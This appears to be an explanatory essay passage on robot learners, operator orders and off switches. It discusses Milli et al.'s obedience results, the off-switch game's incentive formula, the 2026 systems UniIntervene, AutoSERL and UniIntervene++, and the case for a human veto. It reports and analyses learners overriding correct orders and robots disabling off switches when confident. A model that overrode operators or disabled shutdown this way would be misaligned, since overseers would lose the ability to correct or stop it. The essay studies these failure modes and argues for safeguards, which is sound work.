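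The theorem requires the learner to have an accurate model of how the operator errs. An operator may want the pins to last but order fast insertions 80% of the time, because the wear shows only months later. A learner that expects only random slips will conclude that the operator wants speed and override the few orders that were right.

### When the learner's model is missing something

Overriding can also fail when the operator is good. Suppose fast insertion is best for 80% of connectors and gentle insertion is best for the other 20%, whose pins are worn. The operator can see the wear and gives the right order 95% of the time. The learner's model includes speed but not wear, so it infers from most orders that the operator prefers speed and treats the orders for gentle insertion as mistakes. If it overrides them, it is right 80% of the time, compared with 95% if it obeys. If its model included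 wear, it could eventually be right every time.

In simulations by Milli and colleagues, learners with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and some earned less reward than a learner that always obeyed. Learners with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to but still earned more than the always-obedient learner. An engineer who is unsure what the operator cares about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

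Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The learner obeys for a trial period, and for each order it checks whether any set of weights would make that order the best choice. If it often finds none, its model is probably missing something, and it goes on obeying. With a trial of ten orders, this improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were missing. But the test would miss the worn pins, because a learner that knows only about speed can explain any single order by supposing that the operator likes or dislikes speed.

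They advise aiming eventually for machines that judge when to follow orders, but making sure for now that machines err towards obedience.

### The incentive to leave the off switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies similar reasoning to the most basic order, to stop. A robot has a plan whose value to a person is U. It can carry out the plan at once, which counts as bypassing the switch; switch itself off, for a value of 0; or announce the plan and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

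The robot wants what is best for the person but is unsure of U. Its incentive to wait is

E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where π(U) is the probability that the person allows a plan of value U. The first term is the expected value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better alternative.

Suppose the plan is worth either +10 or −10, and the person makes the wrong decision with a fixed probability.

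| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait, if the person never errs | Wait, if the person errs 10% of the time | Wait, if the person errs 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 7 |

In this example, waiting is better whenever the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot never loses by waiting for a rational person, and that it gains if it thinks the plan could be either good or bad. If the robot is certain of the plan's value, waiting is best only when the person is rational. The gain comes entirely from the information in the person's decision. If the switch went off at random, waiting would never beat choosing the better of acting and switching off.

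Sometimes a robot should not defer to the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has good information about what it should do and the toddler has none.

The robot calculates its confidence from its own model, which may leave out something the operator knows. A learner whose model leaves out worn pins may be 99% sure of a fast insertion. It would then calculate that it should ignore an operator who errs 5% of the time, even though the operator is right about the pins. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a related conclusion for people of limited rationality, finding that the robot will disable the off switch unless it is uncertain about what the person wants. The paper therefore warns against building such systems on models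 that leave out uncertainty. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot with too much uncertainty will keep deferring and be too inefficient to be useful.

### Programs that do the operator's job

Three robot systems from 2026 replace most of the operator's live corrections with a program. All three build on HIL-SERL or its predecessor SERL, which learns from demonstrations without live corrections.

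*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, June 2026) trained a network to estimate from camera images how close an attempt is to success. The program steps in when this estimate has stopped rising over the last several steps, but not after a single dip, which is normal when a plug first touches a socket. It then finds a stored moment from an earlier attempt that resembles the current problem and steers towards the better state that followed. On five tasks, average success was 88%, compared with 81% for HIL-SERL, and the share of training steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%. Each task was tested 20 times, so the seven-point gain in success could be luck, but the saving in human effort is much larger.

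*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, July 2026) introduces AutoSERL, which uses simpler rules. A person records one demonstration and marks two points on it, one at a safe distance from the target and one where the held object is in stable contact with it. If the arm strays more than two centimetres from the relevant stretch of the demonstration, the program moves it back. If the arm makes no progress for 20 steps near the target, the program returns it to the safe point and replays the recorded movement. Once the policy completes an attempt with fewer than ten interventions, the program stops intervening.

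On six tasks, including inserting a USB plug and opening a drawer, AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 final tests. HIL-SERL matched this but took 15 to 35 minutes longer on three tasks and was two minutes faster with the USB plug. SERL, with 20 demonstrations and the same training time as AutoSERL, never succeeded on four of the tasks. Objects started in the same positions every time, which made the tasks easier. People still labelled each attempt as a success or a failure.

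It mattered that the program stopped intervening, since when it continued to do so on the drawer task, performance peaked after about 19,500 steps and then declined, perhaps because the policy had come to rely on the corrections.

In *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, October 2026), the program learns when its help is worthwhile. It chooses between leaving the policy in control, steering back towards a successful demonstration, and running a plan with steps such as "open the gripper" and "move to the ring". It learns the value of each choice from the results, with a small penalty for helping. It also withholds help at intervals to test what the policy can do alone. The paper compares four systems on five tasks, with 60 tests per task.

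| System | Average success | Training steps under human control | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% | Record demonstrations, watch and correct throughout |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% | Record one demonstration, mark two points, take over when its rules fail |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% | Take over in unsafe or unfamiliar situations |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% | Record demonstrations, take over in emergencies |

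In an hour of training, 54% is about 32 minutes of steering and 0.77%, the unrounded figure for UniIntervene++, is about 28 seconds. But someone still has to be there for the whole hour in case of an emergency. The figures also leave out any work that went into preparing the plan. Without the plan, the system never succeeded on either of the two tasks where Lin and colleagues tested removing it.

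With UniIntervene++, the program or a person controlled 56% of training steps, slightly more than the human share with HIL-SERL, so the learner did not need less help overall. On a ring-moving task, though, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as it improved.

AutoSERL scored lower in this comparison partly because its rules did not suit some of the tasks. The rules assume that the robot already holds an object and has to bring it to a single target, but the tasks included picking up a ring and folding a towel. Lin and colleagues were also testing their own system against a rival's.

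### What a substitute inherits

A program that learns from a person does not necessarily copy that person's clumsiness. Liu and colleagues gave AutoSERL a deliberately poor demonstration that took 99 steps, and the finished policy did the task in 54. By then AutoSERL had stopped helping the policy, and the reward favoured shorter routes.

A mistake about what counts as success is harder to recover from. If the person who labels attempts accepts plugs that are only half inserted, UniIntervene's network would learn to give those states a high value. The program uses the same estimates to decide when an attempt is in trouble and which stored states to steer towards, so it would steer the robot to half-inserted plugs and then would not step in. The reward during practice would probably contain the same error if it came from the same person's labels. The classifier that blocked dangerous moves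 in the 2017 Atari experiments showed that a few bad labels can have wide effects.

A substitute may also copy what the operator did without checking what the operator checked. Lin and colleagues show an attempt in which AutoSERL's gripper closed beside the ring and missed it. The program guided the arm back to the demonstrated path, and the robot continued the delivery with nothing in its gripper. The program's rules compare the gripper's position with the demonstration, and the position was fine. A person would have seen the empty gripper at once. This is a single example, chosen by the makers of a competing system, but the cause is clear from the rules.

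UniIntervene++ handled the empty gripper correctly because its plan includes reopening the gripper and trying again. But it could still miss an empty gripper when it withholds help to test the policy, because it measures how far the gripper has moved along the demonstrated path. A policy that followed the path while carrying nothing could pass, and the mistake would show up only when the attempt failed to earn its reward.

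None of these experiments measured whether people take longer to notice errors when a program makes most of the corrections. There is reason to expect that they do, since an operator who has to rescue the robot every minute knows something is wrong, while one who watches a program do it may not. But a program's errors are easier to investigate once somebody suspects them. An engineer can read AutoSERL's two-centimetre rule directly, and can replay the same situation and get the same response, which is seldom possible with a tired person.

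### Should a person keep a veto?

A veto lets a person stop the learner but not choose what it does instead. Deciding whether to keep a veto is harder when the learner is usually right.

A veto can lower average performance. In the off-switch example, a robot that is justifiably 95% confident earns 9 by acting at once and 8.5 by waiting for a person who errs 10% of the time. The loss grows if the robot improves and the person doesn't. The person may also be too slow to prevent an accident, and stopping can itself be dangerous, as when a car halts on a motorway. If people rarely use the veto, it may give them a false sense of safety.

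The main argument for a veto is that the average comes from the learner's own model, and the veto protects against errors in that model. Suppose the model occasionally misses a danger that makes a plan worth −100, and the person still makes the right decision 90% of the time. The veto then raises the expected result of such a plan from −100 to −10, a gain of 90, but lowers that of every ordinary plan by 0.5. It improves results overall if more than about one plan in 180 contains such a danger. The learner cannot use its model to estimate how common these plans are, because the model misses the danger in them.

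This argument depends on the person noticing something that the learner misses. If neither can detect worn pins, the person will approve the same bad insertions and the veto will only add delay. The argument also depends on stopping doing little harm. A cautious operator who stops a good insertion wastes a few seconds, whereas allowing a bad one may destroy a circuit board. Stopping a surgical robot halfway through a cut may be as harmful as letting it continue, so a veto there would need a safe way to hand over control.

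If the operator has a veto, the learner should not be able to weigh it against its own confidence. A robot that obeys the off switch only when its calculation favours waiting will ignore the switch when it is confident and wrong, which is when the person most needs it. UniIntervene++ keeps human takeover outside the choices its program learns to make, so the operator can still take the controls however highly the program rates its own plan.
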